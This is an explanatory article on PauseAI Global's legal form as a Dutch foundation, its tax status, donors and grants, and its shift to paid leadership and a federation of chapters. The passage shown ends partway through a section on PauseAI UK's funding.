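# PauseAI Global: funding, legal structure and governance

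## From volunteer network to Dutch foundation, 2023 to 2024

PauseAI is a grassroots movement that campaigns for an international pause on the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, until such systems are provably safe and under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in May 2023 and, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page, put his job on hold to do so. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as the head of a Dutch software firm, Ontola.io, and a co-founder of Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in decisions. The movement's name came from an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk, asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Volunteers first met and planned protests on a server on Discord, a group-chat platform.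 On the Effective Altruism Forum, PauseAI described itself as a "community of volunteers". Since February 2024, a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, has coordinated the movement under the name PauseAI Global.

### The founder's case for a legal body

Meindertsma argued for incorporation in a thread on PauseAI's Discord server, dated 16 November 2023 according to the thread's identifier. His main reason was that a legal entity "is essential for receiving funds". He added that it would help set up a governance structure and make the cause sustainable. The Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK) explains in *Board member of a Dutch stichting, rules and duties* that a Dutch foundation can sign contracts, open a bank account, apply for grants and receive an inheritance.

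He expected PauseAI to need several legal entities because it worked across borders, and he thought hiring employees would be far less complicated with one in each country. He still wanted a central entity to coordinate, and he proposed basing it in the Netherlands, partly because he lived there and partly because other campaigning organisations, including Greenpeace, had their legal headquarters there.

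He had in mind an "ANBI stichting", a Dutch foundation with the tax status for public-benefit organisations. He contrasted it with a vereniging, a membership-based association. The choice between the two settled who would hold formal power in the coordinating body.

### A board and no members

The Dutch Civil Code defines a stichting (foundation) as a legal person with no members, intended to use capital allocated to it to achieve an objective stated in its articles, according to the English wording in Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). It defines a vereniging (association) as "a legal person with members", in the translation in Legislationline's *Dutch Civil Code (excerpts)* (2014). An association therefore has a members' meeting that takes important decisions. A foundation has no such meeting and no shareholders, as the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce and Statistics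 Netherlands explain in *Foundation*.

The board controls a Dutch foundation. A civil-law notary draws up a deed containing the statutes (the articles of association), which set how many directors must attend, how many votes a resolution needs and who may sign. *Incorporation of a foundation*, a guide by the Dutch law firm AMS Advocaten, lists the procedure for appointing and dismissing directors among the statutes' minimum contents. The founders can write that procedure more or less as they like. They may let the sitting board choose its own successors or give the choice to an outside group. They may also add a supervisory board, but the law does not require one. The board decides on later changes to the statutes, under whatever amendment rule they contain.

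PauseAI's volunteers and donors therefore have no vote on the board, the budget or the strategy unless the statutes grant one, even if they have organised protests for two years or given €50,000. They can try to persuade the directors, stop giving, or leave.

A judge can dismiss a foundation's director, but only at the request of the Public Prosecution Service or an "interested party", according to AMS Advocaten's *Dismissal of the board*. Judges decide who counts as an interested party using a test set by the Dutch Supreme Court. The firm gives a member of the foundation's supervisory board as an example of someone who passes, but PauseAI lists no supervisory board. A volunteer or donor might still pass, depending on the facts of the case, but they would have to argue for standing, which a member of an association doesn't need to do to vote at a meeting.

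It is hard to establish from outside whether PauseAI's statutes soften any of this. PauseAI does not post the statutes, which set out how PauseAI Global's directors take and lose their seats, on its legal page, and a search found no copy elsewhere online. The Business Register has them on file, since the directors of every new foundation must deposit an authentic copy of the deed there.

### The foundation of 13 February 2024

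PauseAI's *Legal Information* page gives the founding date of Stichting PauseAI as 13 February 2024 and its goal as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI." The board's three directors are Meindertsma, the founder, as chair, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. Barten also directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public debate about existential risks, and had previously co-written an article on the subject with Meindertsma. The earliest version of the legal page and the May 2026 version list the same three people.

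Directors receive no pay, only reimbursement of their costs. PauseAI also writes that it may spend its funds on hiring staff or freelancers, "excluding the board". An earlier version of its *Legal information* page had only "hiring people" in that passage, but already included the ban on paying directors.

According to *Foundation*, Dutch practice allows a director of an ANBI foundation to be its employee only if the foundation also has a supervisory board. Without one, Meindertsma could chair PauseAI Global or draw a salary from it, but not both.

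### ANBI status, step by step

To become an ANBI, a foundation must apply to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, which grants the status by formal decision, according to its *Application for a decision*. PauseAI went through this process after incorporation. An early version of its *Legal information* page lists the status as "in progress", while later versions date it from 13 February 2024. The tax authority therefore seems to have approved the application some time after the founding and backdated the status to the foundation's first day.

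Belastingdienst's *What conditions must be met by an ANBI?* lists the conditions for ANBI status. At least 90% of the organisation's efforts must serve the public benefit. This concept is broad. A government letter on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, gives examples ranging from welfare and science to religion and nature conservation, and presents the variety of aims among ANBIs as a merit of the system. The organisation and the people directly involved in it must also meet integrity requirements. It needs a current policy plan, and its costs must be in reasonable proportion to its spending. If it dissolves, its remaining assets must go to a similar public-benefit purpose.

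Several conditions bear on who controls the money:

- No person may treat the charity's assets as their own, and no director or policymaker may have majority control over them. AMS Advocaten add that an ANBI foundation needs at least three board members, which is exactly the number PauseAI has.
- The charity may not hold more assets than its work requires. PauseAI at first wrote that it would save any excess funds for future activities. By May 2026 it had replaced this with a promise to hold no more capital than is reasonably necessary for the continuity of planned activities, which is close to the wording of the tax rule.
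- Directors may receive an expense allowance or a modest attendance fee and nothing more. The official explanation of the rules, in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Uitvoeringsregeling Algemene wet inzake rijksbelastingen 1994* (2013), the government gazette, ties this limit to membership of the body that determines policy. An ANBI with paid leaders, as PauseAI Global later became, therefore has a reason to keep policy in the hands of its unpaid board.

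None of the conditions barred PauseAI from having members. The same explanation in the gazette refers to both associations and foundations on the public list of ANBIs. Sports clubs and similar associations usually fail the test because they mainly serve their own members, but that reason does not apply to a campaigning association with a public aim. Meindertsma could have chosen an association, but he picked a foundation, which he knew as the go-to structure for this kind of body.

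#### What a donor gains

The status exempts the charity from Dutch gift and inheritance tax under certain conditions. This is narrower than the general tax exemption Meindertsma described on Discord, because a foundation that also runs a business usually pays corporate income tax on the profits. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

The size of the relief depends on the kind of gift. The current rules appear in a parliamentary exchange of April 2026, van Dijk and Sterk (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA)*. A one-off gift counts only above a threshold of 1% of the donor's income, with a minimum of €60, and only up to 10% of income. Sletterink's guide for entrepreneurs, Sletterink (2023), in *What tax benefit do I gain when I give to charity?*, has an example that adapts easily to PauseAI once one removes a bonus reserved for cultural charities. A donor with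 an income of €30,000 gives €500:

- The threshold is 1% of €30,000, or €300.
- The deductible part is €500 minus €300, or €200.
- At the rate of 35.75% that Sletterink gives, the donor saves €71.50 in tax, and the gift really costs €428.50.

A gift of €300 or less would save this donor nothing. If the donor signs an agreement to give the same amount every year for at least five years, there is no threshold, and the only ceiling is €1.5 million a year. The whole €500 is then deductible, and the saving rises to €178.75 a year. Belastingdienst's *C biljet 2025 Toelichting* (2026), the notes to a tax return for people living abroad, explains that high earners do not gain in proportion to their tax rate, because the tax authority reduces the benefit of deductible gifts for people in the top bracket.

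These benefits apply only to Dutch tax, so they are worth nothing to supporters abroad who don't pay it. That limits how much the status can help an international movement raise money.

#### What the charity must publish

In return, an ANBI must publish information about itself online. Belastingdienst's *Publishing ANBI information on a website* lists its name and tax number, contact details, purpose, the main points of its policy plan, the names and positions of its directors, its pay policy for directors and staff, a report of activities and a financial statement. Charities that raise money from others and have an annual income above €50,000 must use a standard form. The government's stated reason, in the Staatscourant text, is that taxpayers, donors and beneficiaries have an interest in seeing how charities work.

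PauseAI's legal page of May 2026 covers most of this list. It has the policy plan, the directors and their pay rule, and it refers to lists of protests and media appearances as the report of activities, but it has no entry on staff pay. The list doesn't include the full statutes or the names of donors, so a charity can meet every item on it and still leave the public unable to tell who funds it or how its directors are chosen.

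An ANBI must publish its accounts within six months of the end of its financial year. PauseAI made its first financial year unusually long, from 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, and promised an annual report by 30 June 2026. Someone who donated in the foundation's first week could therefore wait more than 28 months for the first official figures. A search found no published copy of the report. The legal page did not have one in May 2026 either, but the deadline had not yet passed.

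### The British and American companies

By the time the Dutch foundation existed, two sister companies already did. PauseAI listed all three on the early version of its legal page, each with its own registration:

| Body | Legal form | Date | Person named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK Ltd | British limited company | 28 December 2023 | William Baird, director |
| PauseAI US | California nonprofit public benefit corporation | 24 January 2024 | Holly Elmore, contact |
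| Stichting PauseAI (PauseAI Global) | Dutch foundation | 13 February 2024 | Joep Meindertsma, chair and contact |

Stichting PauseAI cannot have set up PauseAI US, because PauseAI US is twenty days older. The American body had its own entity number in California and its own contact person, and nothing on the legal page indicates that it was a branch or subsidiary of the Dutch one. It was a separate legal person from the start, and it still was when the two organisations fell out in 2026. Separate organisations can still bind themselves to each other by contract, for instance over the use of a name. PauseAI Global would have needed some such agreement to have authority over PauseAI US, because neither the shared name nor the word "Global" in the foundation's title gave it any.

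The arrangement matched what Meindertsma had sketched on Discord, with several national entities and a central one to coordinate them. In late 2025 PauseAI still described itself as one international entity and several national ones, with national groups responsible for strategy in their own countries. By May 2026 the legal page covered only the Dutch foundation.

According to PwC's *Improvement opportunities and potential changes for ANBIs*, a Dutch ANBI may fund an organisation that lacks the status if it can show that the money serves the ANBI's own public-benefit purpose. Earmarking the grant for a specific project and monitoring the spending will generally be enough. PwC also reports considerable uncertainty among charities about whether they could support foreign sister organisations at all, and whether they could do so year after year.

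## Where the money came from, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI Global had received about €715,000 by 2 December 2025, according to the donor list updated that day on its funding page. More than half came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit whose open letter gave the movement its name.

| Donor | Amount | Share of €715,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 59.2% |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13.3% |
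| Conjointly, a market-research company | €83,000 | 11.6% |
| An anonymous individual | €36,952 | 5.2% |
| Lightspeed Grants, through Greg Colbourn | €27,528 | 3.9% |
| Lightspeed Grants | €18,410 | 2.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | €9,463 | 1.3% |
| Manifund, various individuals | €8,221 | 1.1% |
| Smaller listed gifts, together | about €16,000 | about 2% |

The three largest donors gave 84% of the total. SFF and Manifund, two of the best-known funding routes for small AI safety groups, together gave about 2.5%. Excluding FLI's funding, PauseAI Global raised about €292,000 in its first two and a half years.

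The listed gifts add up to about €718,000, slightly more than the stated total. Rounding, fees or a late entry could explain the difference. But the total doesn't appear to include any gifts outside the list, even though PauseAI also takes donations by bank transfer and PayPal and sells merchandise to raise money. The list therefore can't show how much small supporters gave.

PauseAI's 2024 fundraising appeal, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, put the share of its funding from individuals at about 80%. On the December 2025 list, individuals account for at most 22%, counting every smaller gift as coming from a person. The FLI grant explains a good part of the fall.

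### The grant from the Future of Life Institute

A search found no Future of Life Institute (FLI) record of the €422,961. FLI's *2025 Grants* has no entry matching PauseAI Global, but this is weak evidence because the page covers only some of that year's grants; FLI lists many others under their calls for proposals.

The grant would fit one of those calls, the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, which offered up to $5 million for grassroots campaigning on AI and for work with groups such as unions and churches. The institute expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000 and planned to decide in June 2025. PauseAI Global's grant was worth roughly $490,000 at that summer's exchange rates. One of the funded projects also set out to "normalize an international AI scaling moratorium", which is close to PauseAI's aim. These similarities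 don't prove that the money came from this call.

If it did, PauseAI Global could not have spent the grant freely or counted on a second instalment. FLI wanted specific projects with timelines and measurable results, and warned that requests for general support of an existing organisation were unlikely to succeed. It capped overheads at 15%. For projects lasting several years, it awarded and paid only the first year's funding at the outset, and later payments depended on satisfactory progress.

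### Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Three entries in the table, worth €55,401 or about 8% of the total, are linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn was the main funder of both Lightspeed Grants and SFF.

Lightspeed was a fast grant round that the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023. Lightcone picked about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and their networks, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The organisers thought an applicant could describe a project in one to two hours.

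The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published the Lightspeed results together with its own. PauseAI received $20,000, and a project called "Colbourn AGI Moratorium" received $30,000. At about €0.92 to the dollar, these amounts correspond to the €18,410 and €27,528 on PauseAI's list. Colbourn, a private donor, therefore seems to have received a Lightspeed grant himself and passed it on to PauseAI.

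Lightspeed and SFF had similar applicant pools that year. Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF included them in its own calculation to avoid accidentally funding anyone twice. PauseAI got nothing further from SFF in that round. It also got nothing from FLI, the round's other funder, which became PauseAI's largest donor by the end of 2025.

SFF's own process is slower and has two stages. Under the rules for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund works as follows:

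1. The applicant fills in one form, which also counts as a request for a speculation grant. This is a quick grant that a single trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval.
2. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. Without one, an applicant gets in only if one of the round's evaluators, called Recommenders, adds the application by hand, which rarely happens. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.
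3. The Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. For each organisation they assess, they estimate how valuable a further dollar would be at each level of funding. An algorithm takes the Recommenders in turn and gives out money where each of them values it most. They then discuss the result and revise their estimates.
4. The funder decides how much weight each Recommender gets and can still change the final amounts.

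A funding round takes six to eight months. Nonprofits must have charity status or a host charity that takes the money for them, so the Dutch foundation gave PauseAI Global a way to apply that a group of volunteers on Discord did not have.

A speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund counts towards the main round's award. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes one case where the award was larger than the grant and one where it was smaller. Apart Research had already received $20,000 when the Recommenders settled on $294,000, so it was due another $274,000. AI Safety Info had already received $60,000 when they settled on $47,000, so it kept the $60,000 and got nothing more.

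PauseAI is not among the recipients of SFF's 2024 round, which recommended $19 million in grants, although the system ought to suit a protest movement, which tends to divide funders. SFF designed it to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The €9,463 on PauseAI's donor list was probably a speculation grant that led to no award in the main round, since it is close to $10,000, a common size for speculation grants in that round.

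### Manifund and Greg Colbourn

Manifund is a website where charities and individuals post projects that anyone can donate to. It also gives chosen people budgets to award grants from, which is called regranting. PauseAI's list gives the source of the €8,221 from Manifund as "various individuals", which suggests ordinary donations, and there is no evidence that any of it was a regrant.

In its 2024 appeal on Manifund, PauseAI asked for €42,000 to pay 20 local organisers a small stipend for a year. It promised to spend the money only on organisers until it reached the goal, and to put any surplus towards hiring. It warned that organisers might lose their initiative if it controlled them too tightly, and that some might misrepresent the dangers of AI if it vetted them too little.

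Donors on Manifund often explain their gifts publicly, and some who gave to PauseAI expressed doubts. Michael Dickens thought it was too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but considered it a good bet because so few groups did public advocacy. Michaël Trazzi, who gave a small amount, noted that PauseAI had organised few protests in 2024 and said he knew of none with 100 people in one place. Lucie Philippon praised the work overall but found some of PauseAI France's messages "click-baity and somewhat misleading".

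Colbourn gave $90,000, less Manifund's fees, and described it as general funding that would complete the stipend appeal and pay for new staff. He complained that the big funders in AI safety still put nearly all their money into technical research, which he did not expect to succeed in time. He also urged other people with a net worth of seven figures or more to give similar amounts.

The Manifund entry on PauseAI's list is far too small to include this gift, so PauseAI must have counted it under Colbourn's own name, where it would make up most of the €95,000. Including the Lightspeed money he passed on, about €122,500 reached PauseAI Global through him, which is 17% of the total and more than came from any other source except FLI.

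### PauseAI US

PauseAI US raised its money separately, though often from the same people. Its founder, Holly Elmore, received $88,900 from Lightspeed in 2023 for a project listed as "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", more than four times what PauseAI received under its own name. SFF's Speculators later approved several grants to PauseAI US, but it got nothing from the main round of 2024 and made an emergency appeal on Manifund. Colbourn gave $90,000 there too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then gave it $200,000, according to FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026), published on 12 May. The award is probably older, because the project description matches an entry in FLI's 2025 grassroots programme word for word. FLI's grant to PauseAI Global was more than twice as large.

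### What the money paid for

By late 2025, PauseAI Global had used its funds to pay two contractors, to hold the first PauseCon, a training conference for its volunteers, and to give microgrants and stipends. It had planned a larger staff. In an undated roadmap, from a time when it had about €90,000 in the bank, PauseAI set out what it would do at different levels of funding:

- With no new money, it would hire an organising director.
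- With €200,000, it would add a social media director, a video creator and a web designer.
- With €600,000, it would add directors for campaigns, press and policy.
- With €1.2 million or more, it would fund national and local chapters more generously and hire a public relations agency.

PauseAI advertised the first of these posts in its listing *Organising Director* as a full-time job, either remote or in Utrecht. Most of the other hiring had to wait until after 2025.

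#### Microgrants

PauseAI announced on Discord that each microgrant would be less than €1,000 and would fund a single project, such as an event, a video, a survey or a newspaper article. The first pool was €20,000. Half came from PauseAI's Lightspeed grant, and Colbourn promised the other half.

The procedure was informal. A volunteer described the project and its cost in a public forum on the server and tagged the microgrants team. Someone from the team then replied privately to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. PauseAI normally paid only once the work was done, so the volunteer bore the costs and the risk until then. By the time of the roadmap, PauseAI had funded more than €40,000 of projects, which would mean over 40 grants if each had stayed within the original ceiling.

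By May 2026, PauseAI had made the scheme more formal:

| | Original scheme | Rules of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | Under €1,000 | Under €2,000 |
| Application | Public post on Discord | Form |
| Who decides | Microgrants team | Organizing Director and CEO |
| Payment | Normally after the work | Normally in advance, once the recipient signs a grant letter |
| Afterwards | No stated duty to report | Report and receipts within a month |

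Applicants now had to sign a volunteer agreement first, and chapters needed a signed memorandum of understanding with PauseAI Global. Under the rules, the money might not be spread evenly across regions, because funding decisions followed PauseAI Global's strategy. The grants were small, but they gave PauseAI Global some influence over which local projects went ahead.

#### Volunteer stipends

The stipends rely on a Dutch tax rule that lets a nonprofit pay a volunteer up to €2,100 a year tax-free, according to Meindertsma's PauseAI Discord thread *Volunteer stipends*. Payments are also limited to €210 a month and €5.50 an hour for people aged 21 or over. The money has to cover expenses as well as time, so a volunteer who takes it cannot also claim for travel or flyers. Meindertsma saw this as an advantage because it avoided the paperwork of reimbursements.

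PauseAI asked volunteers for an average of eight hours a week in return for the full €2,100. Over a year that is 416 hours, or about €5.05 an hour before expenses. The tax exemption applies only in the Netherlands, so volunteers elsewhere might owe tax on the money. US citizens and residents could not apply because PauseAI US managed its own volunteers.

The Manifund appeal required each organiser who received the stipend to hold at least six events a year, three of them aimed at direct impact, such as protests or letter-writing workshops. On Discord, Meindertsma also wanted recipients to attend meetings and "follow the global strategy". He listed the chance to set guidelines among the scheme's benefits. PauseAI Global had no members it could instruct, but for about €40 a week it could get an organiser's written commitment. Applicants sent the agreement to Meindertsma. Under later rules in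 PauseAI's *Volunteer stipends*, volunteers committed to six months, and PauseAI Global allocated places according to its strategy and budget.

Stipends still depended on small appeals after the FLI grant. In December 2025, PauseAI asked the public for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers through 2026, half the number it had hoped to fund in 2024. Several donors promised to match contributions, and PauseAI told supporters that their gifts would count double. The donor wall on the campaign's donation page had 15 entries at one point.

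### Money received and money spent

In 2026, PauseAI wrote that it had achieved everything since its start in 2023 on under $600,000. This looks hard to reconcile with the donor list. The €715,000 on the list was worth about $830,000 at the December 2025 exchange rate, and the claim covers several more months than the list.

The larger figure is most likely income and the smaller one spending. In that case PauseAI Global had spent at most about €515,000 by mid-2026 and had at least €200,000 of the listed gifts left, plus whatever it had raised in the meantime. That would fit an organisation that received most of its money in one large grant and had only just begun to hire. Alternatively, FLI may have paid only part of the grant it awarded, or PauseAI's own figure may exclude the money that Colbourn passed on.

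The foundation's first annual report should settle most of this. Without a published copy, there is no official figure for what the contractors, PauseCon or the stipends cost, or for how much PauseAI Global had in the bank when it began hiring its paid leaders.

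## Paid leadership and the federation of chapters, December 2025 to mid-2026

Before PauseAI Global had paid leaders, volunteer teams did most of its work. Each team had a leader, a Discord channel, a shared folder and a document describing its responsibilities, according to PauseAI's organisation page in late 2025. In a job advertisement, PauseAI (2024) wrote that it had no paid staff, although some volunteers worked full-time.

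A PauseAI list from October 2024 included the board as one of the teams, alongside onboarding, microgrants and data science, so the board was not clearly senior to the others. Meindertsma led both the board and the microgrants team. Maxime Fournes led onboarding, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US led another team.

A leadership group of about twenty people shaped the movement's direction. Different members came to each meeting, so a decision could depend on who turned up that week. Other decisions emerged from discussions on the Discord server.

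National groups were loosely tied to the central organisation. To start one, a volunteer opened a project channel on Discord and contacted an "Oversight team", which could help with money and materials. PauseAI's instructions for starting a group did not include signing an agreement. It expected the groups to follow its global strategy and adapt it to their own country.

### The Executive Team

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant made paid leadership possible. In September 2025, PauseAI announced the grant in its newsletter and advertised four paid posts: policy director, community manager, and leads for the British and French chapters. It already had an organising director, but later advertised that post again, along with one for a communications director.

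Fournes became CEO in December 2025. He had worked as a machine-learning engineer, joined PauseAI in November 2023 and spent two years building its French chapter, full-time and unpaid. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at the animal advocacy organisation PAZ, took over in France. PauseAI did not explain in the announcement who chose Fournes or how.

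PauseAI's leadership group then shrank in two steps. In February 2026, PauseAI listed a leadership team of six, including Joseph Miller, who heads PauseAI UK and was the team's only serving chapter head, and two people responsible for software and technical operations. By March, PauseAI had replaced it with an Executive Team of three, none of whom headed a chapter.

PauseAI set out the new division of work on its organisation page that month:

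| Body | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | Maxime Fournes | Strategy, governance, budget, major external relationships, global operations |
| Organising Director | Irina Tavera | Volunteer growth, support for chapters, running campaigns, managing national directors |
| Communications Director | Jonathan Moody | Messaging, media relations, content |
| Board | Joep Meindertsma (chair), Otto Barten, Michiel van den Ingh | Approves strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes |
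| Advisory Council | Experienced volunteers, by invitation | Advises the Executive Team |

The paid leaders set strategy and allocate resources, but the unpaid board must approve the strategy and the budget, in keeping with the ANBI rules. The board stays out of daily operations, so its influence depends mostly on how closely it examines the plans Fournes brings to it.

The Advisory Council took over part of the role of the old group of twenty. It meets monthly and can raise problems from anywhere in the movement. Under its "disagree and commit" principle, members may argue against a proposal but respect the Executive Team's decision once it has been made. Senior volunteers who had helped to set the direction could now only advise on it. PauseAI also reduced the volunteer teams to three (operations, onboarding and communications) and put a paid staff member in charge of each, although a volunteer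 may still lead the daily work.

PauseAI also moved its decisions from Discord to a database, where someone must record each significant decision, who made it, when and why. Volunteers inside the system can use these records to trace responsibility, which was not easy with a changing group of twenty. The database is internal, so it does not help outsiders.

#### Hiring and pay

According to PauseAI's *Organizing Director Vacancy* (2025), the organising director would plan international campaigns, set up and manage national groups, train their leaders, convene their meetings and help with fundraising. The job was remote and paid €40,000 to €60,000 a year, with a €500 bonus for anyone who referred the successful candidate. PauseAI's *Communications Director Vacancy* (2025) offered the same terms. Both directors report to the CEO.

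The country leads answer to the organising director. PauseAI offered a 12-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000 for the British post and wanted someone to both design and carry out the national strategy. The French post had the same pay and contract length but less freedom, because France already had an association with its own board, teams and strategy. PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)* required the director to refine that strategy and coordinate with the French board "while maintaining reporting lines to PauseAI Global". The advertisement included no rule for resolving disagreements between the two bodies.

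These four posts would cost €170,000 to €240,000 a year at the advertised rates, before employer contributions and Fournes's own pay. The FLI grant of €422,961 could cover them for 21 to 30 months if PauseAI Global spent it on nothing else. The organisation therefore needed another large source of income fairly soon under the new structure. By mid-2026 it had hired its executive team and several country organisers, but still had no policy director.

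### The Federation Charter

PauseAI Global (2026) set out its relationship with local and national groups in a Federation Charter dated 26 March 2026. The charter divides the network into three tiers according to maturity, accountability and the support each receives. Most of the movement falls into the Local Group and Chapter tiers.

A Local Group is an informal gathering in a city or country, and it may belong to a national chapter. A Chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together. It must meet all the obligations of a Local Group, plus additional ones. PauseAI also designates some chapters as "of high strategic importance", and PauseAI Global pays their directors directly. These chapters may correspond to the third tier.

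PauseAI's guide for national groups, from the same month, fills in much of the detail:

| | Local Group | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets in | Approval from the country's chapter lead or the Organising Director | A signed memorandum of understanding, approved founding documents and named leaders |
| What it owes | Use of PauseAI's materials only with permission; media requests passed to the national chapter | Monthly and quarterly activity targets, reports to PauseAI Global, regular calls |
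| What it receives | Access to resources and a listing on the website | Coaching, help with strategy, contacts of volunteers in the country, and the chance to apply for microgrants |

The targets are demanding for people with other jobs. Even a chapter with fewer than 20 active volunteers should bring in at least five sign-ups a month, collect 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement, and hold a social event and a campaign action. It should also post on social media three or four times a week, maintain a list of press contacts and stage a public protest every quarter. Its leaders send notes of their planning meetings to PauseAI Global and meet the organising director every month, and its communications lead joins a call every fortnight.

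PauseAI describes these as targets and accepts that not every chapter will always meet them. If a chapter falls short for three months without explaining why, the organising director contacts it. The chapter may then get help to rebuild, or it may drop back to the informal level. PauseAI mentions no vote or appeal at that stage.

### What the centre can withhold

PauseAI Global's strongest formal tool is the brand licence, a revocable agreement that lets a chapter use the PauseAI name. Every chapter also adopts the same set of documents: core values, a mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and a code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct, which gives the organisation a basis for deciding who can be a member.

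The centre also wants full control of the shared tools, web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it can grant or withdraw access. It had not achieved this by mid-2026, so a chapter that lost its licence could keep posting to its existing followers from any account it still controlled.

PauseAI Global also has influence over the chapters because many new volunteers sign up through PauseAI's central website, and PauseAI Global passes their details to the chapter in their country. A chapter that left would have to find its own recruits.

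PauseAI Global has the least control over the chapters that have grown the most, because they would lose less if it revoked their licence. An informal group with a PauseAI email address and a page on the central website could lose nearly everything that identifies it. A chapter with its own legal entity, bank account and staff would lose its name and have to rebuild its public profile, but the organisation would survive.

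#### What chapters decide alone

Chapters must stay within the common documents but decide almost everything else: which politicians to lobby, which events to hold, whom to work with and how to raise money. The Executive Team consults chapter leaders before choosing the themes of international campaigns, and the leaders then adapt those themes to their countries.

Chapters have used this freedom. PauseAI Germany issued its own statement calling on the government to support red lines for AI, and 152 professors signed it. PauseAI France asked municipal election candidates to make pledges on AI safety, and turned its campaign around the G7 summit into a kit for other chapters to use. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) describes a campaign for a British AI liability bill and a volunteer platform that the chapter built for itself.

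### A press request to a new city group

Suppose volunteers in Leipzig want to start a group, and a national broadcaster soon asks them for an interview. Benjamin Schmidt, co-lead of PauseAI Germany, explained part of the route in the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), a funding appeal by Fournes and Matilda da Rui of PauseAI UK. Put together with the federation's other rules, it would run roughly as follows:

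1. The volunteers ask the German chapter for approval. A full-time volunteer who manages local groups plans the first event with them, travels to Leipzig and helps with flyers and online publicity.
2. The group joins a monthly call with other German groups. The national chapter tracks its results and tries to keep it going if its leader leaves.
3. When the broadcaster calls, the group passes the request to Schmidt. It would do the same with a regional newspaper, but the national team could probably deal with that alone.
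4. Schmidt contacts PauseAI Global, where the request goes to Moody, the communications director.
5. Moody helps to choose and prepare a speaker, who would most likely come from the German chapter.

The last two steps are less settled than the others. PauseAI's March 2026 guide made each chapter's communications lead the primary contact for the national press. A few months later, its leaders said that important or national requests go up to Moody. Schmidt wrote that requests go to the centre if they are "high level enough", and acknowledged that the federation model did not yet cover every such case explicitly. PauseAI could combine the two rules by letting the chapter answer the journalist while Moody advises. If the chapter and Moody disagreed about a message, the centre would probably have more leverage, because the chapter would have signed up to its messaging guidance and the centre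 would hold the licence.

### How far power runs both ways

PauseAI's leaders say the federation balances power between the central organisation and its chapters. They compare it to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without waiting for the brain. They think an organisation run entirely from the top would be expensive and lack grassroots legitimacy, while one run entirely from below would be incoherent and easy to take over. They worry about "entryism", in which outsiders join a group to change its purpose, and about chapters drifting towards general hostility to AI.

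The worry has some basis, though a shared message can evidently weaken without a hostile takeover. In the discussion under the appeal, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter tries to bring its public message back to extinction. A participant in the London march of February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker there had not mentioned existential risk.

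Another commenter relayed a more fundamental objection, that a movement that gains a lot of political support may lose control of it to more skilled political operators. AI companies might, for example, set up a sham body for self-regulation, win it a place in the official system and use it to block their competitors. PauseAI's side replied by pointing to the movement's single clear demand, its culture, its nonpartisan approach and its mix of central and local power. On the risk of someone capturing the leadership itself, they cited the current structure and the commitment and integrity of the people in charge.

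That last answer is thinner than the rest. If a chapter drifts, the centre can revoke its licence. Chapters have no comparable power if the centre drifts. They have several ways to make themselves heard:

- monthly meetings with the organising director;
- consultation on campaign themes;
- meetings of national representatives;
- the Advisory Council, for those whom PauseAI invites.

These channels can be useful. At one meeting of national representatives, a volunteer from Australia proposed guidelines for ethical investment. Within minutes, someone from another chapter who had a background in climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit the guidelines, and gave examples from greenwashing. But none of these channels gives chapters a seat on the board or a vote on the strategy, the budget, the choice of CEO or the charter.

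Meindertsma, who chairs PauseAI Global, also sits on the board of PauseAI UK, but no current chapter head sits on the board of PauseAI Global.

In the charter, PauseAI Global promises to respect the "sovereignty" of groups and chapters, and they do have a good deal of freedom in their daily work. Formally, however, the arrangement is closer to a franchise, in which a central owner licenses its name on conditions, than to a federation whose members elect their leadership. The chapters' main protection is that PauseAI Global depends on them for most of the campaigning and they can leave. The threat to leave is more credible when a chapter can fund itself.

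### PauseAI UK has to raise its own money

PauseAI UK could not fund itself in early 2026. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI Global had paid, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Although a British company had existed since 2023, the chapter had operated as a division of PauseAI Global and had not asked for its own donations.

Some of this money paid for work that benefited the whole movement. PauseAI UK organised both PauseCons on behalf of PauseAI Global, in London in June 2025 and in Brussels in February 2026. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had attended the first, initiated and funded the second.

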